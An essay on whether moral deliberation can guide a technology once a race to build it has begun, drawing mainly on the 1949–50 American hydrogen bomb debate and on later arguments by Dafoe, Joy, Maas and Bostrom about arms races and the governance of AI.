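# Can moral deliberation guide a technology once a race to build it has begun?

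## The question and the terms it needs

A technology race is a contest in which each party develops a technology faster, or with less care, because it expects a rival to do so. The classic cases are nuclear arms races, and many people now describe the development of artificial intelligence in the same terms. The ethical and political question is whether anyone can still decide on moral grounds that a technology should not exist, or should be developed more slowly, when somebody else is already building it.

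On the strategic-necessity view, moral deliberation cannot guide a technology once rivals are developing it, because strategic reasons then determine what people do. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), describes a common form of this view in the debate over AI, which is that careful developers who delay only leave the technology to less scrupulous ones. Opponents who hold the restraint view think societies can refuse, abandon or long delay a technology even when they have strong incentives to build it. Others hold the steering view, that people can seldom stop a race but can choose its speed, order and safeguards.

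### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

The American dispute over the hydrogen bomb is a nearly pure example of this situation. The weapon, which its designers called the Super, uses an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, so the only limit is the size of bomb that an aircraft or ship can carry.

President Harry Truman announced on September 23, 1949, that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union (The New York Review of Books). Five weeks later the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists advising the US Atomic Energy Commission, met to consider an all-out effort to build the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. None of the eight members present endorsed it. Six of them, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that such a bomb "should never be produced". The physicists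 Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate opinion calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

The five commissioners who received this advice split three to two against the bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reproduces a written exchange between two of them, Lewis Strauss and the physicist Henry Smyth. Strauss asked whether it was reasonable to assume that the Russians were able to build a Super, and that they might try. Smyth answered yes to both questions. Strauss then asked whether the United States could afford not to have one. Smyth wrote "I don't know" and asked in return whether the country could afford the international situation for which it was partly responsible.

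Strauss's third question covers most of what people say changes once a race has begun. When a rival appears, refusing to build the weapon no longer keeps it out of the world and only determines who has it. Commissioner Gordon Dean argued in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to Truman, that renouncing the weapon would grant the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly". There is also less time. The same memorandum warned that the country would need "vigorous action now" to be reasonably sure of having the bomb as soon as a determined Soviet effort could produce one. On November 23 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Secretary of Defense that sole Soviet possession of the weapon would be "intolerable", and that the military considerations "decisively outweigh" the social, psychological and moral objections.

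People can deliberate about the morality of a technology in the middle of a race to build it, as they did with the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. Galison and Bernstein found no scientist at the wartime Los Alamos laboratory who had voiced a moral doubt about pursuing it. Oppenheimer backed it during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, backed it again from early 1947, and turned against it once more shortly after the Soviet test, this time even if the Soviets were to build it. The Soviet test, and the crash programme that some advisers proposed in response, started the serious moral argument. But the opponents lost, and on January 31, 1950, Truman ordered the work to continue. The harder question is whether such deliberation can guide what happens.

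### Moral and strategic reasons

Moral reasons concern what someone owes to others, including foreigners and people not yet born, while strategic reasons concern what serves one's own position, given what rivals will do. Fermi and Rabi gave moral reasons against using the Super. They wrote that no ethics could justify it if that ethics grants a human being dignity "even if he happens to be a resident of an enemy country", and they warned of hostility lasting generations and of uninhabitable land.

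In 1949 the Super's opponents argued from strategy as well as conscience, so the two camps can't be divided along those lines. Lee DuBridge, president of Caltech and one of the six, made a purely strategic argument against the bomb. The area an explosion destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with a thousand times the energy destroys only a hundred times the area. DuBridge thought thirty atomic bombs would do as well as one Super against any realistic target. Each Super would use fissionable material and reactor time that could otherwise make eight atomic bombs. After allowing for further costs, he put the Super's advantage at two or three to one per unit of area.

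Those who favored building the Super also had moral arguments. Senator McMahon asked what the ethical difference was between one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that destroyed the same area. When critics called the weapon's destructiveness unprecedented, Strauss replied in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that people had once said the same of the atomic bomb. Galison and Bernstein conclude that Strauss saw the fullest commitment to the bomb as the scientific and military community's highest moral obligation to the nation. Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, gave as his reason his responsibility to make sure the country could defend itself.

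Truman's reason is both strategic and moral, because a government owes its citizens protection. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*, an essay on when states may develop weapons that change how wars are fought, argues more generally that a state that leaves its people vulnerable commits "its own kind of moral failure". The essay adds that an adversary's willingness to break norms does not license a state to break them too.

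If the rival gave up, Truman's duty to defend the country would remain but would no longer require this bomb, while Fermi and Rabi's objection would not change. The rival's conduct can outweigh such an objection without removing it. Fermi seems to have thought that it did, since he reluctantly concluded that America would have to develop the Super if the Soviets did. A person in that position still has moral reasons and is acting against some of them. The strategic-necessity view makes the stronger claim that those reasons no longer apply.

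### The stages at which a choice can fall

"Building" a technology covers at least seven stages at which someone can stop, slow down or go on: research, development (turning a result into a working design), testing, production, deployment, use and abandonment. The General Advisory Committee listed the work still needed to turn the idea of the Super into a weapon: a supply of tritium (a rarer form of hydrogen, easier to ignite), more theory, the engineering of designs, and a programme of instrumented tests. It gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years.

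The stages can overlap. The committee thought that only an actual test would show whether a design worked, so nobody could fully explore the Super without developing and firing it. Agreeing only to research it was therefore an unstable compromise. Truman's decision also came in steps. In his January statement, he said only that the Commission was to "continue its work." In March, he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

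Some rules apply early in a technology's development. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state, in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, to determine whether its use would break international law. The text makes no exception for a state whose rival has already started. Other rules apply later. In the 1860s the Russian army acquired exploding bullets for blowing up ammunition wagons, and its war minister thought it improper to fire them at troops. Russia then called a conference in St Petersburg, where states agreed in 1868 to ban exploding projectiles under 400 grams. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* uses this case to distinguish developing a weapon from fielding it, and allows that a state might sometimes develop a prohibited weapon as leverage for a ban. It also acknowledges that a state that has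 developed a weapon may find its use and spread hard to control. Maas's definition of restraint also covers late choices, since it includes a decision to withhold indefinitely from developing a technology, "or at least" from deploying it.

### The argument in steps

Stated in full, the argument for strategic necessity has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The technology gives whoever has it a large advantage.
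2. A rival is really developing it.
3. Our refusal would not stop the rival.
4. Nobody can undo an invention.
5. Therefore only a strategic choice remains.

Each premise can fail independently of the others, and each is tested separately below. The history of the hydrogen bomb already shows where they can be challenged.

DuBridge used arithmetic to attack the first. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* would make it stricter by requiring that a technology prevent a disadvantage an adversary could exploit. By that standard, an advantage alone does not justify the harm a technology risks.

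In 1949, the second premise was an assumption. Strauss asked what was reasonable to assume. According to the Commission's memorandum, the Russians knew the ideas and could probably build the bomb about as fast as the Americans. But the committee's majority thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would produce one within a decade.

On the third, the physicist Edward Teller, the weapon's most constant advocate, wrote to Fermi in 1945 that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", and that they could only delay it by some years. Teller meant this as a reason to go ahead, but a delay of some years would be a significant effect. In December 1949 the committee endorsed a memorandum with a stronger claim, that American work on the Super would inevitably help the Soviet effort. If so, refusing to build it might itself slow the Soviets down.

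The fourth premise rests on the uninvention argument that giving up a technology is futile or dangerous because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build it. Much depends on what counts as knowing how. The Commission believed that the general principles of the Super were already common knowledge. The committee's majority still thought mankind "far better off" without a demonstration that it could work. Both could be right, since years of work lay between the principles and a working bomb.

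Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them directly, because they describe facts about rivals and machines and the conclusion is about which reasons count. The argument needs a further premise, presumably that a moral prohibition loses its force when obeying it means defeat. The philosopher David Luban has put this principle in almost those words for the case of war, writing that if one cannot technically win under a prohibition, "the prohibition has no force". One can accept every factual premise and still reject this principle. Smyth came close to doing so when he granted Strauss's first two points but not the third.

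### Dual use, mutual fear and two games

A dual-use technology is one whose peaceful and harmful uses rest on the same knowledge, materials or equipment. Refusing it means giving up the benefits too, and a rival's civilian programme can look just like a military one. The Super was unusual in this respect, because the Commission saw no peacetime application for the reaction or its materials. Maas lists AI's dual-use character among the reasons a global ban on it is hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce.

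A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state feel less safe and respond in kind. It can arise even if neither state wants a fight. The Commission told Truman that if both countries went ahead with the Super, they would "intensify in a new way the arms race" between them. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, feared that much of the world would take an American programme as a sign that the United States was resigned to war.

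Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, has two simple models of a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. An unenforced promise not to race is worthless, because each side gains by breaking it. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only for fear that the other will. Good evidence that the other side is holding back can then be enough to end the race.

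Much of the 1949 dispute makes sense as a disagreement about which game the two countries were playing. Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Fermi and Rabi proposed a mutual pledge, and argued that even without inspectors the United States could probably detect a Soviet test and could answer it from its stock of atomic bombs. The committee's majority favoured unilateral restraint, holding back without any promise from the other side, which fits neither game. They did so partly because they thought atomic bombs would be about as effective as hydrogen bombs for reprisal, whatever the Soviets built.

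### The Collingridge dilemma

Races also face a problem of timing that would exist even without a race. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, observed that a technology is easy to change early, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996) retells his example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but they could not foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time they could see the damage, they had built too much around the car to alter it easily.

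The dilemma is too strong, since taken strictly it would make control hopeless. Croy objects that most technologies lie between the two extremes and that people can predict their consequences to some degree; by 1990 one could say far more about the electric car than anyone could have said about the petrol car in 1908. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that new machines often do harm through familiar physical and chemical processes, and that regulators have often acted late but effectively, as they did with car pollution.

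Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe Collingridge's remedy as keeping several options open and preferring decisions that people can easily correct if they prove wrong. A race makes this harder because it shortens the early period when change is easy, and because changing course later also means losing ground to the rival. Croy thinks that when time is short, as in the race to the moon, a less flexible path may be as reasonable as Collingridge's remedy or more so.

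The Super escaped half of the dilemma because its main harm was its purpose, which the scientists could describe before anyone knew how to build the bomb. They were less sure about fallout. The Commission thought that perhaps ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, and was waiting for an answer. Smyth made essentially Collingridge's point thirty years before him when he told Truman that a decision against the bomb was "more easily reversed" than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Smyth would have had to weigh that advantage against Dean's potential monopoly.

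## The view that strategy takes over once development has begun

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave the strategic-necessity view its most careful foundation in 2015, with a theory he called military–economic adaptationism. Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained the theory again in a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. It starts from the fact that groups differ in which technologies they adopt and how they use them. According to the theory, when a choice makes one group richer or stronger in war, its neighbours either copy the choice or lose resources to that group. Critics of determinism used to object that a technology only opens a door and forces nobody to walk through, and Dafoe answered that military and economic competition "forces us through".

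This competition works at several levels. Inventors can build whatever they like in a workshop, but an invention has to make money to spread, and the economy that supports it has to survive military competition with its neighbours. Wars are rare, and most people who adopt a technology are not under attack at the time, but Dafoe thinks they respond to attacks they can imagine. Just as aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes, governments try to work out what would happen if they fell behind.

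Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them to stop making guns. The policy lasted roughly two centuries. In 1853 an American naval officer, Commodore Perry, arrived with steamships and showed the Japanese the power of the ships' cannon. After some fifteen years of upheaval, a new government began learning all it could from the West. Competition did end Japan's refusal, but only after the refusal had worked for several generations.

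Dafoe himself limits the theory's scope. Scholars who study the people who designed and argued over particular machines tend to conclude that choices and ideas matter most, while those who study whole centuries tend to conclude that technology's path was more or less fixed. He thinks both can be right, just as wind explains the ripples on the sea and the Moon explains the tides. So his theory is strongest on questions like whether industrial countries would all end up with steamships, and much weaker on whether one government will approve one weapon at a given time. People who invoke strategic necessity are usually arguing about the second kind of question.

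Earlier writers had reached similar conclusions by other routes. The French thinker Jacques Ellul held that people do choose, but under pressure from *la technique*, his term for whatever works best. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) that inventions come in a fairly fixed order because each one needs the knowledge and skills left by earlier ones. He also thought that machines had this much influence on history only in the period when capitalism had freed technical change and people had barely begun to build institutions to guide it.

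Oppenheimer gave the most personal version of this view in November 1945, when he told the scientists at Los Alamos that they had built the atomic bomb because it was "an organic necessity", and that a scientist cannot stop such a thing. His claim is about curiosity, so it would hold even if the United States had no rival, and a treaty between rivals would do nothing to curb that curiosity.

### The duty not to fall behind

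Dafoe's theory explains what happens to societies that abstain, but leaves open whether a government ought to join the race. In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020), Anthony Pfaff makes the moral argument for joining, which is that a state owes its people protection. Abstaining is then no longer innocent, because it may leave the government's own people less safe.

Pfaff thinks this duty has limits. He argues that when governments let necessity override their moral commitments, they undermine the rules that restrain all states, which makes war more likely and puts the citizens they meant to protect in more danger. He asks states to weigh a technology's moral effects, necessity and proportionality before acquiring it, and accepts that they may decide its benefits don't justify the moral harm.

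Anyone who defends a race by appealing to the duty to protect their people is making a moral argument, so this defense can't show that moral reasons have stopped counting. That duty has to be weighed against other duties, including those owed to the people the weapon would be used against, and someone has to judge how much protection the weapon would provide.

Sometimes the duty to protect even favours refusing to build a weapon. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that the hydrogen bomb might leave the United States more vulnerable than the Soviet Union, because the largest versions could be delivered only by ship or boat. The commissioners added that by 1956 the new bomb might not let America destroy a much larger area in retaliation than it could by making more atomic bombs. Lilienthal went further, arguing that Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap solution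 to their security, and that a Super programme would feed this illusion and could reduce the country's overall strength. A president who cared only about Americans could have refused the bomb for those reasons.

This leaves the more modest claim that, once a rival is building a weapon, the duty of protection usually outweighs the other duties. That may well be true, but it describes the usual result of weighing the duties, and people still have to weigh them each time.

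### The hydrogen bomb decision

The hydrogen bomb is the case that best fits the strategic-necessity view, because people with real authority raised explicit moral objections and lost. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York describes the mood of the time. In 1948 communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union had blockaded Berlin, and in early 1949 the People's Liberation Army took Peking. Many people in the West saw a single communist bloc advancing. The bomb's advocates believed that giving it up would mean second-class status or eventual surrender.

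In the first part of their report, the scientists on the General Advisory Committee urged the country to give high priority to studying how to produce more fissionable material, and to do more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield. They also strongly favoured the "booster", an atomic bomb with a little hydrogen fuel added to increase its blast. Although they were not asking the country to disarm, all of them were reluctant to see the United States go first with the Super. They disagreed over what kind of promise the country should make.

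The six who signed the majority annex wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the hydrogen bomb. They wrote that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage", that using such a bomb would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They also thought that an American programme would not deter the Russians from starting one, and that by refusing, the United States could set an example and put some limit on how total a war could become. When a government panel examined Oppenheimer's loyalty in 1954, he said the committee had told the commissioners that its opposition could not be permanent and unqualified. But according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he conceded that the annex he had signed opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort.

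Fermi and Rabi wanted the president to invite other nations to join their proposed pledge and, at the same time, to tell the world that starting such a programme was wrong on fundamental ethical principles. Fermi said at the 1954 hearing that his idea had been to "outlaw the thing before it was born". *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) uses the phrase as the heading for his testimony. The pledge did not depend entirely on trust. A country could have done a good deal of the work secretly on paper, but the last and most important step towards a usable Super was a test explosion, which other countries could probably detect.

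Truman received the full report as an appendix. The commissioners' memorandum described the pledge in one sentence, as a promise to hold back only if the Soviet Union did too. The commissioners' own recommendations were closer than their three-to-two split suggests. Lilienthal, Smyth and Sumner Pike advised against the bomb "at this time". Smyth wanted fresh negotiations on international control, and an early review of the decision if they failed, but he did not want American policy to depend on any particular Soviet act. Even Dean and Strauss, who favoured the bomb, proposed approaching Moscow through secret channels first and building the bomb only if that failed or looked unlikely to produce results soon.

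Some of the pressure came from Washington. The commissioners told Truman that a congressional subcommittee had just returned from Berkeley and Los Alamos enthusiastic about an immediate programme, and that the full committee would probably act within weeks. They also wrote that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project". If Truman had said no, he would have had to contend with Congress as well as the threat from Stalin.

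Truman took the question to three advisers: Acheson, Lilienthal and the secretary of defense, Louis Johnson. They met him on January 31, 1950, for about seven minutes. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, later recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, heard that they could, and said that in that case the country had no choice. This is an unusually clear statement of the strategic-necessity view by someone with the power to act on it. Truman's question was about Soviet capability, and nobody at the meeting could have told him with confidence what the Soviets were actually doing.

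The order was more cautious than that exchange. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, Truman directed the Commission to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, and to agree with the Department of Defense on the scale and pace of the work. He would announce that the work was continuing. Officials were to release nothing further without his approval, although the commissioners had told him in November that public discussion was necessary and desirable.

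The people who drafted the decision knew that a feasibility study might lead to a stockpile. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a review of American strategy that Truman ordered alongside work on the bomb, quotes their advice. They had considered whether studying feasibility would prejudge the larger question of whether to stockpile the weapon, and they expected a successful test to greatly increase the pressure to do so. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, the acting secretary of defense, William Foster, later pointed out that Truman's letter had also called for simultaneous work on the bomb's ordnance and on aircraft to carry it. Truman had therefore ordered preparations to deliver the weapon while the question of stockpiling it was supposedly still open.

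Nobody yet knew how to make the weapon, either. Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) records that in August, seven months after the decision, scientists still could not say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or made economic sense. One of their main questions was whether a cylinder of deuterium lit at one end would burn along its whole length. Early in 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that seemed workable. The committee's opposition faded, which Oppenheimer attributed to the design, telling the 1954 hearing that it was technically so sweet that one could not argue about it. Oppenheimer's organic necessity explains more of this change than Dafoe's competition does.

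The United States exploded its first full-scale thermonuclear device, code-named Mike, on November 1, 1952, with a force of about ten million tons of TNT (ten megatons). On August 12, 1953, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 0.4 megatons that burned some thermonuclear fuel. It first tested a design comparable to Teller and Ulam's on November 22, 1955, with a force of 1.6 megatons.

### Whether Truman missed a chance

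Historians still disagree about whether this could have gone differently. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, argued in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the government had missed a real chance because nobody in it seriously explored an agreement to ban thermonuclear tests. A second opportunity came in 1952, when Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, urged the government to postpone the Mike test and first propose to the Soviets that neither side test such a weapon.

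Andrei Sakharov is the best witness against Bundy. He began working on the Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1948, more than a year before Truman's decision. He wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Beria, the security chief who ran the nuclear programme, and that they would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness. Sakharov knew the programme from the inside and by then had no reason to flatter the Soviet leadership, so his judgment deserves a lot of weight. But it is a judgment about Stalin, who died in March 1953, four months after the Mike test. If the Americans had put off the test, as Bush wanted, they could have made the offer to Stalin's successors before either country had exploded a hydrogen bomb, though nobody knows whether the successors would have accepted.

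York's argument does not depend on Soviet goodwill. He had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and had no aversion to nuclear weapons, yet he concluded in 1975 that the committee's advice had been basically correct. The dates allow a rough check. The Mike test came thirty-three months after Truman's order. If the United States had started only after the Soviet test of August 1953 and taken just as long, it would have tested its own bomb around May 1956, about six months after the Soviet Union's most advanced test. In the meantime it would have relied on a large stock of atomic bombs. The biggest purely atomic design, which the Americans tested two weeks after Mike, yielded half a megaton, slightly more than the Soviet bomb of 1953.

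This estimate is crude. Teller and Ulam might have found their design later without the pressure, and the Soviets might have moved faster or slower without the Mike test to respond to. The estimate also relies on facts that nobody had in 1950, when the advocates feared a Soviet lead of years. But if it is roughly right, the United States could have waited for proof of a Soviet programme and lost very little. The first premise, that having the weapon sooner would give a large advantage, was the one that failed. Truman asked only about the second premise, and the majority had already told him that atomic bombs would do about as well in reprisal.

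### Prediction and hindsight

Defenders of the strategic-necessity view can point out that the United States and the Soviet Union both built the hydrogen bomb, despite objections from some of the best-informed scientists in America. This is good evidence, but weaker than it appears. If Truman had followed his committee's advice, the same theorists could have explained that just as easily by saying that atomic bombs already met the need, so competition put no great pressure on him. Because the view fits either decision, the one he made does little to confirm it.

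Dafoe acknowledges part of this difficulty as a methodological challenge. If people act on competition that they only imagine, an observer can equally well say that an ideology of military greatness or of capitalism drives them. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) argues that historians of war, who write mostly about tactics and leadership, can also slip without noticing into explanations in which the technology decides the outcome.

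A bigger problem is that the theory does not predict when the pressure will prevail. Besides Japan, Dafoe uses an example from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electricity. British towns long kept their own small power stations, which Hughes thought suited British ideas of democracy, and the country moved to a more national grid around the Second World War, when local supply had become too expensive. The pressure eventually prevailed in both cases. The lack of a date may not matter to someone who wants to know whether humanity will have some technology in three hundred years, but the date is most of what matters to a government considering a ten-year delay.

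The theory predicts that countries will adopt technology faster when they face more competition. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested this on about two centuries of records. They found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread among more states, and they argue that leaders push adoption to avoid being open to attack or coercion. That supports Dafoe's mechanism. But countries get most of their technology from abroad, so the study measures how quickly they adopt things that already exist and work. The finding is also a general tendency with plenty of room for exceptions, so it cannot show how a particular government will decide about a weapon that nobody has yet built.

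If Dafoe is right, countries should also rarely refuse to build a technology when it is decisive and their rivals are close, and should refuse more often when an ocean, strong allies or a good substitute protects them. The Super was a borderline case by this standard, because the United States had an excellent substitute and built the hydrogen bomb anyway.

### Inevitability in the Senate

The belief that nobody can stop a technology affects what politicians try to do. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI held by a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee in 2023 and 2024. She sorted passages from about fifteen hours of recorded testimony by 21 witnesses into themes. Industry witnesses kept saying that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that building it serves American values, and senators repeated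 these ideas.

William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since the algorithms are public and anyone can send software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said of experts' calls for a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. He thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out slowing a technology he considered dangerous.

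The study can't show that industry gave the senators the idea. Leach did the coding alone and presents representative examples, so a reader can't tell how often anyone disagreed. Her figures also don't quite match, since she counts 21 witnesses in one place and gives industry ten of sixteen participants in another. The order of events also weakens her argument. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. The senators also heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two AI researchers who had signed a public letter calling for a pause. Blumenthal knew of this alternative and thought it unrealistic, perhaps for his own reasons.

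The idea could be correct even if Leach is right about where the senators got it. Companies that sell AI benefit when legislators think limits are hopeless, which is a good reason to check their witnesses' claims but not to assume they are false. Dafoe has a similar interest now that he works for Google DeepMind, but he developed his theory in the early 2010s, years before he joined. He has also answered the complaint that talk of inevitability takes away citizens' power to choose. He told 80,000 Hours that people who want to change history need an accurate picture of what is possible, or they will spend their effort where the system will cancel it out.

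His reply works better for some of these statements than for others. Dally was right that nobody can recall an algorithm once it is public, and that was true whatever the Senate believed. Blumenthal was predicting what people would do about a pause, and as chairman of a subcommittee considering AI legislation, he was one of the people who would decide.

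## The views that leave room for moral choice

People who reject strategic necessity disagree about how much anyone can choose. Advocates of restraint and advocates of steering both favour slowing dangerous work, so people often confuse the two, but only advocates of restraint think a dangerous technology can stay unbuilt.

### Joy's relinquishment

Bill Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, made the best-known modern plea for refusing whole technologies in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He warned about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom. An engineered germ or a tiny robot, unlike a bomb, might make more of itself, and Joy knew from his work on networks how things that copy themselves can get out of control. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants, but he expected the new technologies to need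 little more than knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups.

Joy reached his answer by ruling out the alternatives. He rejected emigrating into space because it would abandon most of humanity. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet that would fight runaway nanomachines, but Joy objected that nothing could prevent it from attacking living things. He also thought that such defences would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the original threat. This left him with what he called relinquishment, which means holding back the most dangerous technologies by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

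Joy conceded that ideas "can't be put back in a box" and that an arms race over these technologies would be very hard to end once it began. His case therefore depends on acting before a race starts, and it offers less help once one is under way. In 2000 he believed there was still time. He saw no enemy comparable to the one the Manhattan Project's scientists had feared, and thought only habit, commerce and a competitive need to know were driving the technologies' development.

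Joy's one encouraging precedent was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons. In his account, the country did so mainly for security rather than moral reasons. These weapons take enormous effort to create, but others can then copy them easily, so the country would be safer if it never developed them. The General Advisory Committee had endorsed a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

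Joy expected enforcement to be difficult but not impossible. Inspection is hardest when forbidden work looks like permitted work, as it often does when a technology has a large market. He accepted that companies would lose some secrecy and everyone would lose some privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to have the courage to report violations.

Critics called Joy's proposal unrealistic almost at once, with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) appearing within weeks. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that the developments Joy feared were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

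Joy's timeline is another weakness. He thought the breakthrough to general-purpose nanomachines was quite likely within twenty years, and nobody has built one yet. If governments had followed his advice, they would have given up useful research to prevent something that was not close. He could reply that waiting until a danger is certain means waiting too long, which is Collingridge's dilemma again.

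### Maas's survey of unbuilt technologies

Maas uses history to answer the charge that restraint is unrealistic. In Verfassungsblog, he assembled cases in which people delayed, dropped or never began developing a technology that many at the time thought was inevitable. The cases include weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have considered or begun. He says his longer list has about 160 candidates, many of which still need analysis.

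Some of these are only delays, for which he gives six kinds of cause:

1. Nobody noticed an easy improvement. People had woven cloth for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, which carries the thread across the loom, appeared in 1733.
2. Inventors and investors were unsure of the law. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.
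3. Local taste favoured something else. Electric cars matched petrol cars' share of the American market in the 1900s, but buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring.
4. A government forbade it, as the Tokugawa rulers did with guns.
5. Officials fought each other. Such quarrels held up India's nuclear weapons and the early Soviet force of intercontinental missiles.
6. An earlier choice had already taken the money and attention. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have lost decades because the available hardware favoured a rival approach.

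Few of these causes involve a moral decision. Nobody refused the flying shuttle, and weak batteries may explain the decline of the electric car at least as well as ideas about masculinity. But the delays count against the belief that a useful technology arrives as soon as it is possible.

The deliberate refusals on Maas's list bear more directly on the question, but the reasons for them are also mixed. In some cases, people thought the technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. In others, political instability or infighting was decisive. Maas finds genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases, and a country's concern about its standing is partly strategic.

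Maas believes that the known cases understate how often restraint happens. People remember dangerous weapons and failed arms control, but weapons that nobody built appear in footnotes, if at all. Teller is famous for the hydrogen bomb, but far fewer people know that he also planned a ten-gigaton weapon, a thousand times as powerful as the Mike test, that was never built. When people do remember an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that its backers would otherwise have raced to build it.

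The distortion could be large. Suppose governments consider a hundred dangerous weapons, build thirty and drop seventy. If historians know about all thirty that were built but only seven of those dropped, they will count thirty built out of thirty-seven considered, or 81 per cent, when the true rate is 30 per cent.

Nobody knows the real numbers, though, and many of the forgotten ideas may have been useless. To refute the strategic-necessity view, Maas would have to count refusals only among technologies that work, offer a large advantage and are already being built by a rival. His survey does not separate those out. He concludes only that the record of restraint is imperfect, but better than one would expect if countries simply followed their rational interests.

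Maas also concedes that several features that helped in the past are absent or weaker in AI. Some abandoned technologies needed a long series of steps with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way. A nuclear-powered aircraft earns nothing until it flies, so hardly anyone has much reason to continue once a government cancels it, whereas companies can sell each generation of AI to help pay for the next. In other cases a single institution controlled the whole line of work, or the public disliked it. Maas added that AI has few of the characteristics that have made agreed bans on weapons possible. He wrote this in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and the commercial success of chatbots since then has strengthened his point about profits. He treats restraint as a backup strategy and suggests indirect methods alongside treaties, such as changing how policymakers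 see AI or moving investment to different hardware.

### Bostrom's conjecture and the order of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from the opposite expectation, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. As quoted by Anders Sandberg in *Differential Technology Development*, the conjecture is that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain all the "important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide.

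The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular machines, so it could come true without anyone ever building a helicopter if people found another way to hover. It also sets no date. Sandberg mentions Charles Babbage, who envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, although the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts. An opponent of mechanical calculators would have succeeded for well over a century and a half, and the conjecture would still have come true.

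It does not depend on a race, either. Sandberg supports it with the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several actors can do something that affects everyone. Suppose a technology does more harm than good, and each of *n* well-meaning laboratories has a small chance *p* of misjudging it and going ahead. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 per cent, that chance is 64 per cent with twenty laboratories and 92 per cent with fifty. These figures assume that the laboratories judge separately, and they would be lower if the laboratories shared information or coordinated. Protective technology benefits from the same arithmetic, because one willing funder can start work on a vaccine even if all the others wrongly decline.

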